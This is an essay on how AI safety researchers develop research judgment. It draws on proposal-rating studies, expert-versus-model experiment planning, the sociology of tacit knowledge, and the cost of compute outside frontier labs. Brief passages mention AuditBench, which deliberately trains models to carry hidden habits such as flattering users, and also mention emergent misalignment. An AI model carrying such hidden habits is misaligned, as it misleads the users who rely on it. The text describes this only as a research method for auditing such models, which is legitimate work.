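Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 project proposals from 1 to 5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, based on real projects from Anthropic's fellowship program. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, whom that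 researcher had not talked to.

Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence. It was 68% in those cases, which made up only 65 of 353 comparisons. When researchers reported strong confidence without discussion, agreement was 59%.

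Low agreement limits how accurate the researchers can be. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every researcher has the same probability *p* of choosing it, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Two researchers then agree when they are both right or both wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 53%, each researcher is right about 62% of the time. Researchers who were each right 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time. So the scores before discussion are compatible with modest skill but, on these assumptions, not with high skill. If the researchers tended to make the same mistakes, their accuracy would be below 62%.

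High agreement wouldn't prove accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. The language-processing experts agreed with one another more than chance would predict, but their majority was right only half the time. Safety researchers talk to each other, read the same forums and often train in the same programs, so they could easily share a mistaken idea of good work.

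The low agreement may also exaggerate how much these researchers disagree about research in general. All of the proposals came from one model and had passed through several rounds of filtering, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3. Choosing between two mediocre proposals is hard and may not matter much. When a researcher was confident after discussion and scored two proposals at least two points apart, agreement rose to about 80%.

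Baig and colleagues built their 92-pair benchmark from these clearer cases. They estimate that another researcher would agree with its answers 77% of the time, but this estimate combines scores from different people, who may use the scale differently. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best of the models they tested in August 2026, scored 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

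These figures measure agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether those preferences are right. One researcher supplied about 40% of the benchmark's answers, so a model's score depends partly on how closely it matches that person's taste. A model with better judgment than any of the ten researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. The gap between 77% and 60% shows that Fable 5 doesn't yet predict what safety researchers like as well as other safety researchers do, but it can't show who would pick the more useful project.

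Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will carry over to new cases | 23% |
| Different views of what matters, or of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
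| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question behind it | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Experiments could directly settle only the disagreements that stem from the first cause. A researcher who has run many experiments with a technique should have more accurate expectations about it, so someone with little compute would be at a disadvantage. But more experiments wouldn't do much to resolve the 21% of disagreements that came down to priorities. Most of the remaining causes call for more careful reading or clearer writing.

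### Knowing what can be predicted

A researcher whose predictions are often wrong can still make good decisions if they know which ones are reliable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists in other fields can tell which of their predictions to trust. Its 405 questions are about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Some are multiple-choice and others ask for a number or a written answer, so guessing would score well below 50%. Experts got about 20% right.

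The experts also rated how well each result could be predicted without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. AI models had similar overall accuracy, between 14% and 26%, but their accuracy was about 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the question.

This is more encouraging than Kahneman and Klein's warning that feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being right. The two are compatible, because judging whether a question can be answered is different from feeling sure of one's answer, and the scientists may have recognized the kinds of experiment that tend to produce surprises. If alignment researchers can do the same, those with small budgets could skip experiments with predictable results and spend the money on others. The confident safety researchers agreed with their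 colleagues more often, which fits this idea. But their agreement doesn't show that they were right, and Sehwag and colleagues didn't test anyone on AI experiments.

### Forty hours on one chip

Predicting which published idea won is different from planning a series of experiments and changing the plan as results come in. Jaffe and Sherburn's 40-hour test comes closest to testing that kind of planning. An AI agent writes the code, and the participant can see a score on practice data after each attempt. The final result depends on data the participant never sees.

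Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. Each expert made one attempt at one of eight tasks, which included choosing training data, modelling human preferences and making a model resist adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make it misbehave). Before starting, the experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

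On the best attempt at each task, the expert proposed about 49 experiments. A monitoring program rejected about six, mostly because the description was too vague for the agent to carry out, and the expert cancelled about five more partway through. That left about 38, or roughly one per hour of chip time, so the experts were making nearly as many separate decisions as the budget sensibly allowed.

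The strongest experts began by measuring noise. They repeated the same training run to see how much the score changed by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. They also usually changed one thing at a time, so they knew what had made a result better or worse. Claude Fable 5.1, a later version of the model that did best on the proposals, rarely repeated a run and often bundled several training runs into one experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. A mentor could teach someone in an afternoon to spend the first few hours measuring noise, and this habit matters more when there are only forty hours to spend.

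The experts' results varied widely, but each expert made only one attempt at a task, so differences in research taste can't be separated from luck. Each task also had only about three experts, and results are hard to compare across tasks because the problems differed. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each AI model six attempts at every task to average out some of the luck. Doing the same with people would have been expensive, at an average of $9,123 per attempt.

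Very little of that money paid for computing. At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used, 40 hours on the chip cost $100, while the median expert worked for 67 hours at $119 an hour. Many researchers outside the labs could afford that much time on the chip. If they wanted this kind of practice, they would have more trouble finding a free week and a half and a well-designed task with accurate scoring.

The experts showed one clear sign of learning during their attempts. The monitor rejected a 69% smaller share of proposed experiments in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten. Most rejections were for vague descriptions, so the experts had mainly learned to write better instructions for the agent. This doesn't show that they were choosing better experiments by the end.

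The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best experts' results with less than half the compute (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn compared it with the best human attempt on each task, so the typical expert would have been further behind. Opus 5.5 also proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, half as many as the experts. GPT-4, a much older model, proposed 85 and had a multiplier of 0.03. Within a fixed budget, running more experiments doesn't indicate better judgment and can mean that someone is trying things at random.

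Thinking more between experiments seems to help, at least for models. Opus 5.0, the previous version, had a multiplier of 0.58 when set to think briefly and 1.29 when set to think as long as it could, on the same chip for the same number of hours. The intervals overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn pushed it to think even longer, it often wrote down numerical predictions before each experiment and decided in advance what would make it stop, much as Nanda advises people to.

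The tasks favor quick, measurable work. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and most of the experts' final entries combined published methods in a new way, while none contained an invented component. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from two models, which then had to work out what counted as progress. The models' multipliers fell by about half, although with only four tasks this could be chance. Nobody gave the experts this version, which would be more relevant to much of safety research, where a large part of the problem is deciding how to measure things such as deception.

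### Does experience predict accuracy?

None of these studies relates people's accuracy to the number of experiments they have run, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that running experiments improves judgment. Wen and colleagues recorded their experts' papers and citations, Baig and colleagues recruited people with different amounts of experience, and Jaffe and Sherburn had participants from both companies and universities. But none reports whether the more experienced people did better, or whether lab researchers did better than outsiders.

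The samples were also too small to answer the question. Suppose that experience and true accuracy have a correlation of 0.37, the overall figure for practice and performance mentioned earlier, and that researchers' true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Someone who answers nine questions will get a score that varies by about 16 points through luck alone, which hides most of the real difference between people. With more questions each, a study can find the same correlation with fewer people. These are the numbers needed to detect it, by the same statistical standards as in the earlier calculation:

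| Questions per researcher | Time per researcher | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.4 hours | About 660 |
| 25 | 3.8 hours | About 270 |
| 100 | 15 hours | About 110 |

Wen and colleagues had 25 experts answer about nine questions each. The study in the bottom row would be much larger but feasible. It would take about 1,700 hours of researchers' time and no experimental compute, because the answers are already in published papers. The organizers would only have to ask participants how many experiments they had run and how large they were.

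As with practice and ability, a correlation still wouldn't show which caused which. A better study would give extra compute to a randomly chosen half of a group and test everyone before and after. It would have to last long enough for people to learn something, and both halves would need similar amounts of time with mentors.

Such a study could measure tactical judgment, but not other abilities, such as thinking of an experiment that nobody has proposed. For example, researchers did not foresee emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in general. Having researchers choose between two written proposals can't show which of them would have looked for it.

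Strategic judgment would be far more expensive to check. Baig and colleagues used 92 pairs made from 50 proposals, and told the researchers to imagine each proposal as a four-month project for two fellows, with up to $15,000 of compute per fellow each month. Carrying out all 50 would take about 33 years of one person's work and up to $6 million of compute. The results would show which projects produced stronger findings, but it might take several more years to find out whether those findings had made any AI system safer. By then, the researchers' judgment could have changed.

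## How is unwritten research skill passed on, and what happens when tests are restricted?

Nobody has measured whether experience makes alignment researchers better judges, but sociologists and economists have studied how scientists in other fields acquire skill and what happened when they lost their colleagues, their buildings or the right to run their most important tests. Much of the sociology starts from the idea of tacit knowledge, which the physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced. Riding a bicycle is a standard example. Most cyclists couldn't write down how they do it, and children don't learn it from a manual.

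If research judgment is largely tacit, newcomers may depend more on the people they work with than on their own compute. But those people must have learned it somehow, possibly by running many expensive experiments.

### Learning to build a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. Money was not much of an obstacle, because the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and most of that went on mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would already have. Anyone who had built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

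In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Later he also visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Although a considerable literature on the laser had appeared by the time he wrote, nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, and several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins counted twelve such links, four of which involved someone moving to the other laboratory for a long stay.

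Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Even scientists who had seen a working laser often went home, built one that didn't work, and had to go back or telephone with more questions.

One reason was that the people with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. Collins later gave Physics Today the example of a working laser in which a metal frame held a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone with only the circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't include the length of the wire, would naturally put the capacitor on the bench and run a longer wire to the electrode. The longer wire had too much inductance, a property that opposes sudden changes in current, so the laser would not work.

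Scientists also took trouble over details that didn't matter. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes, and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory that received the equations found this impossible. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

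The laboratories seldom helped one another, because they were rivals. One scientist admitted to always telling visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". Another, at a small laboratory, worried that larger ones would pick up its ideas and get ahead. The exception was a government defence laboratory that Collins called Grimbledon. It was so far ahead of the universities that it had little to fear from helping them, and most of the other laboratories learned from it directly or indirectly.

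Some of the missing knowledge was secret, and its owners could have published it if they were willing. Some was tacit, and nobody can publish tacit knowledge until somebody notices it. After that it may be easy to write down, like the advice about the capacitor, which fits in one sentence. A later article on the laser included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

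Collins studied only a handful of laboratories and acknowledged that he had picked a case well suited to his argument. The technique was too new for scientists to have learned it during their training, and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. He also allowed that someone might one day build the laser from published sources. A more important limitation for the question of research judgment is that these scientists already knew what they wanted to build and could easily tell whether it worked. A researcher choosing a project has no such check.

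### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Even when scientists know exactly what they are trying to reproduce, they can fail for a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement that physicists at Moscow State University made around 1980 and that nobody in the West managed to repeat until the summer of 1999. The physicists set a small cylinder of sapphire vibrating and timed how long the vibrations took to die away. The longer the crystal rings, the higher its quality factor, or Q. Western laboratories could not get their crystals to ring for nearly as long as the Russians reported.

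Collins explains that part of the skill is finding a support for the sapphire crystal that absorbs no energy. If the support absorbs some, the vibrations die away early and the sapphire seems worse than it is. Collins, who observed the work at Glasgow University, attributes at least some of the twenty-year delay to missing tacit knowledge.

He also emphasizes trust. A Western physicist whose crystal stopped ringing too soon couldn't tell from the result alone whether they lacked some skill or the Russians had made a mistake. Someone who has only read about the measurement may reasonably give up at that point, while someone who has watched a colleague make it has a reason to keep trying. Newcomers to any experimental field have the same problem when they can't reproduce a published result, and a mentor can often resolve it in a few minutes.

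### Do good mentors produce good scientists?

If a mentor's opinion works like a labelled example, as Nanda suggests, students of the best scientists should do better than equally able students of ordinary ones. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) looked for this effect in records of who had trained whom. The records covered nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, and their 1,167,518 papers.

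Famous mentors attract better students, so simply comparing their students with those of obscure mentors would be misleading. Ma and colleagues instead looked at mentors who had not yet won a scientific prize but later would. These mentors presumably already had the skill that would win them the prize, but students could not yet have chosen them because of the prize. Ma and colleagues compared their students with similar students whose mentors had similar records but never won, making comparisons only within groups of people who were alike on several broad measures.

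Students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as comparable students to win a prize, to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences, or to become what Ma and colleagues call superstars. According to Chemistry World, a superstar has a prize, membership of the Academy and a place among the most cited 25% of the field. These outcomes are rare, so most students of future prizewinners still don't achieve them. For example, if 1% of comparable students became superstars, 2% to 4% of future prizewinners' students would.

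The most successful students worked on their own topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. This suggests that mentors did not help mainly by handing over a promising topic or sharing credit. Uzzi thinks mentors pass on tacit knowledge, and told Kellogg Insight that this works best face to face. His explanation is plausible, but the records cover only careers and publications, so they don't show what the mentors taught.

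Selection is still a problem, because Ma and colleagues could match students only on what the records contained. A student with unusually good judgment might recognize a great scientist years before a prize committee does. Mentors also choose their students, and can see qualities in an interview that the records don't include. The mentor's prize may also have helped the student later, since prizes and elections depend partly on whom a scientist knows. The effect of mentoring is therefore probably smaller than the twofold to fourfold difference.

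The timing of mentorship may also matter. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had both a graduate and a postdoctoral mentor, and found that the postdoctoral mentors made more difference to their success. Perhaps researchers learn the most from an expert once they know enough to ask good questions. But postdoctoral mentors also choose from people who have already published, so they can judge ability more accurately than graduate mentors can.

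In both studies, scientists with good teachers also tended to have good equipment, as in comparisons between AI companies and everyone else. Separating the effects of the two requires a case in which scientists lost one and kept the other.

### Losing people and losing buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) examines how losing scientists and buildings affected the output of university departments in Germany and Austria. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents, and some departments lost many more people than others. Allied bombing during the Second World War also destroyed university buildings unevenly. Departments didn't lose people or buildings because their research was getting worse, so Waldinger could treat later changes in their output as effects of the losses.

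Waldinger found that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its facilities. Output recovered after the loss of facilities, but the fall from losing scientists persisted in the long run. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would drop to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists and about the 48th after losing the facilities. Dismissals of star scientists did far more damage than other dismissals.

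These are effects on output, and a department that loses a productive scientist loses that person's papers even if nobody else becomes a worse researcher. A Clarivate profile of Waldinger describes two earlier studies that bear more directly on learning. In 2012 he found, to his surprise, that established scholars whose colleagues had been forced out did not publish noticeably fewer papers. A 2010 study of mathematicians found that the losses did affect younger scientists. This is roughly what one would expect if skill passes from person to person, since students still need their teachers in order to learn it, while established scientists already have it.

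Waldinger's results are a good reason to doubt that equipment matters more than people, but they are a weaker guide to AI research, where differences in equipment are much larger. An outside researcher may have less than a hundredth of the compute available to someone at a frontier lab, whereas Waldinger estimated the effect of a department losing a tenth of its facilities. Scaling up that estimate in proportion would imply that losing all its facilities would hurt a department no more than losing a quarter of its scientists. That might be nearly true of mathematicians, who can work almost anywhere, but machine-learning researchers couldn't run any experiments without computers.

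The bombed departments also lost general facilities, which they could rebuild after the war. Nuclear weapons designers kept their laboratories and colleagues but could no longer run one particular kind of test, a situation Waldinger didn't study.

### Building a bomb from a description

*Knowing Machines* (1996), by the sociologist MacKenzie, includes a study of nuclear weapons design that he wrote with Graham Spinardi and first published in 1995. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former employees of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States, and examined how other countries had acquired the bomb.

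By 1943 physicists understood the basic idea of an atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, had guessed that about six theorists could solve the remaining theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as learning to mold high explosives without cracks or bubbles.

The Soviet Union then tried to copy an American bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on it and was spying for the Soviets, gave them a detailed diagram and description. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, recalled that the team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

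Besides documents, Britain had over twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid most of the laborious American work. They could list the parts of the bomb clearly, but none knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode, because nobody in the group had done that job. Britain's first explosion came five years after its project began.

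The timing is weak evidence for tacit knowledge, although at first it looks much like what happened with the lasers. Britain and the Soviet Union both had to create an industry to produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with the best instructions. The Soviets, who had no Los Alamos veterans, also finished faster than the British, who did, probably because Stalin gave the project enormous priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the other countries' first test explosions seem to have succeeded. If the skill had been impossible to acquire from a distance, at least some of them should have failed.

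Livermore's early tests did fail, even though its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two bombs, tested in 1953, fizzled, and the first was so weak that it left its test tower intact. But Livermore had deliberately tried an unfamiliar design, which may explain the failures as much as inexperience does.

### What designers learned from tests

By the 1980s, nuclear weapon designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. These programs relied on approximations, and one designer estimated that they explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only 50%. Designers considered a prediction fairly good if the energy released came within 25% of it. They needed judgment to decide which parts of a simulation to trust and to predict how ageing or small differences in manufacture would affect a weapon.

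New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. They learned mainly by working with senior designers, who checked their simulations and their interpretations of test results. One experienced designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and gave up because it was "too dynamic".

Full nuclear tests were scarce long before they stopped. A designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the testing schedule. The United States ran roughly 1,000 tests between 1945 and 1992, or about 21 a year. MacKenzie and Spinardi estimate that the country had between fifty and eighty good designers in the 1970s and 1980s. If they had shared the tests equally, each would have had one every two and a half to four years, or about three or four during a ten-year training.

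Even as a rough average, that is far too few for designers to have learned mainly from their own full-scale tests. They must have learned a great deal from simulations, experiments with conventional explosives, senior colleagues and the results of other people's tests. So an expert community can develop judgment that its members trust even when each of them gets very few expensive experiments. The few full-scale tests were still valuable because they could show that the cheaper methods were wrong. Designers wouldn't rely on a new simulation program until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests.

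### What happened when testing stopped

In 1958 the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing for about three years. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to rely on and trust their simulations more during the pause, especially as some senior staff left. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, the laboratories ran a test to study the decay of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. They found that they had badly underestimated the effects of this decay, which cast doubt on many of the country's weapons.

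This is the best evidence in the weapons case that restricting tests can damage judgment, but it concerns confidence more than skill. The designers grew to trust the simulations more, with no new test results to justify it. It is less clear whether they also became worse at their jobs, because they may have made the mistake about tritium before the pause, in which case the lack of tests only kept them from finding it. The story also relies on memories from about thirty years later, and nobody compared the same designers' predictions before and after the pause.

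The United States carried out its last nuclear test, Divider, on September 23, 1992. Martz (2014), in an account from Los Alamos, describes testing as the most important tool that weapons designers had used for 50 years. In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and former members to discuss the future, and several worried that designers' judgment would deteriorate. One predicted that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially ones they had designed themselves.

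The designers had some reason to exaggerate. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that part of the testimony about judgment came from a campaign against a test ban, and that an elite group whose occupation is under threat will tend to call its skill irreplaceable. But the designers mainly feared overconfidence, which they had seen once before. They also pointed out that later weapons were lighter and had smaller margins for error than those from the time of the first pause, so a mistake in a simulation could matter more.

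The government replaced testing with a program called stockpile stewardship, which began in 1995. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It*, Gusterson writes that in exchange the laboratories could keep running underground experiments with plutonium that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and they acquired some of the most powerful supercomputers in the world. According to Gusterson, the new facilities helped them understand the basic physics better and train a new generation of weapons scientists. The field has now had a generation that invented the bombs, another that learned by testing them, and a third that has never set one off. Even so, senior managers told Gusterson that confidence in the weapons ultimately depends on experts' judgment.

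There is no good measure of whether that judgment has declined. The physicist Roy Schwitters reported in 2018 that the weapons were assessed every year and met the requirements for safety, security and effectiveness. This is some evidence against a decline, but the assessments rely on the judgment of the laboratories' own scientists, which has not been checked against a full test since 1992. Their work also changed when testing stopped, from designing new weapons to maintaining old ones whose designs had already been tested. Someone can be good at maintaining a tested design without being able to create a new one.

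### What carries over to machine learning

Machine-learning researchers can copy each other's work far more easily than the laser builders could. If they publish the code, the data and the settings, someone else can run the same experiment on similar hardware and get nearly the same result. A detail comparable to the length of the capacitor's wire would be in the code even if no one had noticed that it mattered. A small, fully published experiment seems very unlikely to go twenty years without being replicated, as the sapphire measurement did.

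Code shows what researchers finally did, but not how they decided to do it. If Anthropic's researchers published the code for their experiment on inoculation prompting, outsiders would get the final prompts but not necessarily the failed drafts, or the observation that made someone suspect the idea would work. Logs of failed runs would preserve more of this. So would the written predictions that Nanda recommends, if researchers were willing to publish them with the results. Others could then read some of what researchers now pass on in conversation.

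Wen and colleagues' model learned from published results alone to choose between ideas, which seems to conflict with the laser study, but the two concern different skills. The model had to recognize which kind of method tends to work better, and papers contain thousands of examples of that. The laser builders had to find out why one device didn't work, which its inventors had never needed to explain. An alignment researcher needs both skills, and may be able to learn the first from papers but still need help with the second.

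The failed attempts to learn from people who had never built a laser suggest that a mentor's help may be limited by what the mentor has done. A mentor who has only trained small models can teach a newcomer how to design a fair comparison, but may not know what tends to go wrong in a large training run. Compute would then matter to newcomers indirectly, through their mentors' past access to it, and not everyone would need a large budget as long as enough people with experience of large experiments taught or moved to other organizations. However, experienced supervisors are already scarce in AI safety, and those at AI companies may not be free to share everything they know. Grimbledon could share freely because nobody it helped was a serious rival. Frontier labs are also far ahead of most outside researchers, but they compete with each other, and anything they tell outsiders could reach their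 competitors.

Alignment researchers can run complete experiments cheaply, which gives them a great advantage over weapons designers. Someone who trains and tests a small model ten times a day gets more results in a morning than the average designer got from full tests in ten years. For questions about small models, these are full-scale tests, and a modest budget does not restrict the researcher.

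The comparison with the test ban fits better when a researcher uses small models to predict how the largest ones will behave. The small models are then like the designers' simulations. They may be accurate most of the time, and a researcher who never sees them fail could come to trust them too much, as the designers did between 1958 and 1961. But outside researchers still have some access to full-scale results, because the labs publish some of theirs and researchers can test a released frontier model through an API even if they could never have trained it. They could write down what small models lead them to expect from a large one, then check when it is released. The weapons designers had no comparable check, because nobody was carrying out nuclear tests for them.

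Machine learning also changes much faster than nuclear physics. A weapons designer could spend ten years learning from senior colleagues and expect most of the lessons to remain true, but some of what an AI researcher learned from large experiments two years ago may already be wrong. Habits such as measuring noise and changing one thing at a time should stay useful much longer than a feel for how a particular model behaves. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab to teach others can therefore pass on some lasting knowledge, but the rest will soon have to be replaced through new experiments.

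## What can safety researchers outside the labs run?

Researchers have to keep experimenting on AI models to keep up with them, and how hard that is outside the labs depends on the experiment. Asking a model a thousand questions can cost less than a dollar, while training a frontier model from scratch costs hundreds of millions. Outside researchers can't run some other experiments at all, because they would need a model that a company won't share.

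### What experiments cost

Prompting is the cheapest kind of experiment. Companies charge for it by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. On OpenAI's *Pricing* page, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, while GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 and $1.20. An experiment with 1,000 questions, where each question and each answer is 500 tokens long, would cost $30 with Astra or $0.70 with Luna, and half as much if the researcher submitted the questions as a batch. Models that reason at length before answering cost more to study. If Astra wrote 5,000 tokens per answer, the experiment would cost $255 without the batch discount.

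Fine-tuning adds the cost of training. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models hidden habits, such as flattering the user, in some cases by training them on 6,000 conversations per habit. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to have one such habit would cost $150, and testing the model with 1,000 questions would bring the total to about $160.

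But new customers can't buy this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, on May 7, 2026 the company closed fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. In October, OpenAI also retired o4-mini, which customers could previously train for $100 an hour. No matter how large their grant, a newcomer repeating the study of persona-model collapse could now retrain the study's Qwen models but not its GPT models.

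Open-weight models are easier to retrain. The AI company Thinking Machines runs a training service called Tinker, and its *Models & Pricing* page lists prices from about $0.40 to $32 per million training tokens. Training on the same 6,000 conversations and testing the result would cost about $3 with Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and about $210 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion. Tinker keeps the price down by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same technique.

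Reinforcement learning is more expensive because the researcher pays for the model to write many attempts at a task, then pays again to train it on them. A run with 500 rounds of 128 attempts, each 2,000 tokens long, would cost about $130 with Qwen3-8B and $7,300 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is a small run, and some kinds of misbehavior may appear only after much longer training. A Kimi run ten times as long would cost about $73,000.

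To study a model's internal workings, a researcher usually has to load the whole model onto rented chips. One such chip, the H100, has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs about $2.50 an hour at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used. Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in *AuditBench*, just fits on two H100s. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill at least 18, even after compression to four bits per weight.

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) found in *$100K or 100 Days* that academics can pretrain small models, meaning train them from scratch, despite pretraining's reputation for being out of their reach. Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, originally took three days to train on 64 chips. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four chips could train the same model in 18 days, using less than 40% of the chip time. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4,300. The wait may be a bigger problem than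 the price, since a researcher with four chips could complete only about 20 such runs a year.

| Experiment | Approximate cost | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Asking 1,000 questions | $0.70 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to $30 (GPT-6 Astra) | Usage limits and policies |
| Fine-tuning and testing a closed model | $160 (GPT-4.1) | OpenAI no longer accepts new customers |
| Fine-tuning and testing an open-weight model | $3 (Qwen3-8B) to $210 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Few |
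| A small reinforcement learning run | $130 (Qwen3-8B) to $7,300 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Few |
| Eight hours studying a model's internals | $40 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $360 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Running a model across many chips takes skill |
| Pretraining a model with a billion weights | $4,300 | An 18-day wait on four chips |
| Pretraining a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips, data and staff |
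| Testing an unreleased model | Not for sale | The company has to agree |

These estimates are for a single run that works. A real project also includes failed runs and repeats, so it could easily cost ten times as much.

Surveys of academic computing are less useful than current prices for judging the shortage. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics in 2024 about the hardware they had, then measured what it could train. In an older survey, AI researchers worried more about talent and data than about compute. Both surveys predate Tinker and the open-weight models that now come close to the frontier, and neither was a survey of safety researchers. They suggest that compute was not the main obstacle for most academics a few years ago, but they are weak evidence about whether it is for someone who now wants to retrain a model with trillions of weights.

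### Credits, grants and shared machines

Researchers who can't afford an experiment can apply for help, but the amounts vary widely. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after a year. Applicants must belong to a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research, so unaffiliated researchers seem to be ineligible. The full $1,000 would pay for 33 of the 1,000-question experiments with Astra or about 1,400 with Luna.

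OpenAI reviews applications for credits only in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually wait another four to six weeks to receive them. Someone who applies just after a review could wait more than four months, so it would make more sense to pay for a $30 experiment than to wait for credits.

The credits also cover only models that are already public. Interpretability is one of the subjects OpenAI wants to support, but an API is poorly suited to most interpretability research. NDIF, a publicly funded computing project in the United States, points out that commercial services don't let users observe or change a model's internal computations.

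In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced a much larger program, which offers free access to 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes it as a source of models, training and support for scientific work, separate from the API credits. A safety researcher could save a lot of time by using it as a research assistant, but it isn't designed for running thousands of controlled tests on the assistant itself.

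Anthropic has been more selective. According to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, it has given some safety researchers access to its model Claude since 2022, before it began selling the model. Such a scheme can give researchers access they couldn't buy, but only if the company chooses them.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers share models that are already loaded onto its machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes a program that specifies which internal values to read or change, and NDIF runs it remotely. Access is free, and researchers don't have to pay for separate copies of the model. The largest language model NDIF advertises is Llama 3.1 405B, which would otherwise need at least 11 H100s at 16 bits per weight. However, that model dates from July 2024, so it is more than two years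 old.

Thinking Machines offers credits for retraining models on its own service. In its *Tinker* announcement, it promised research grants starting at $5,000, with a reply within about a week, and $250 per student for university classes. In August 2026 it added grants of up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). The largest grant would pay for about 240 rounds of fine-tuning and testing with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or six of the small reinforcement learning runs.

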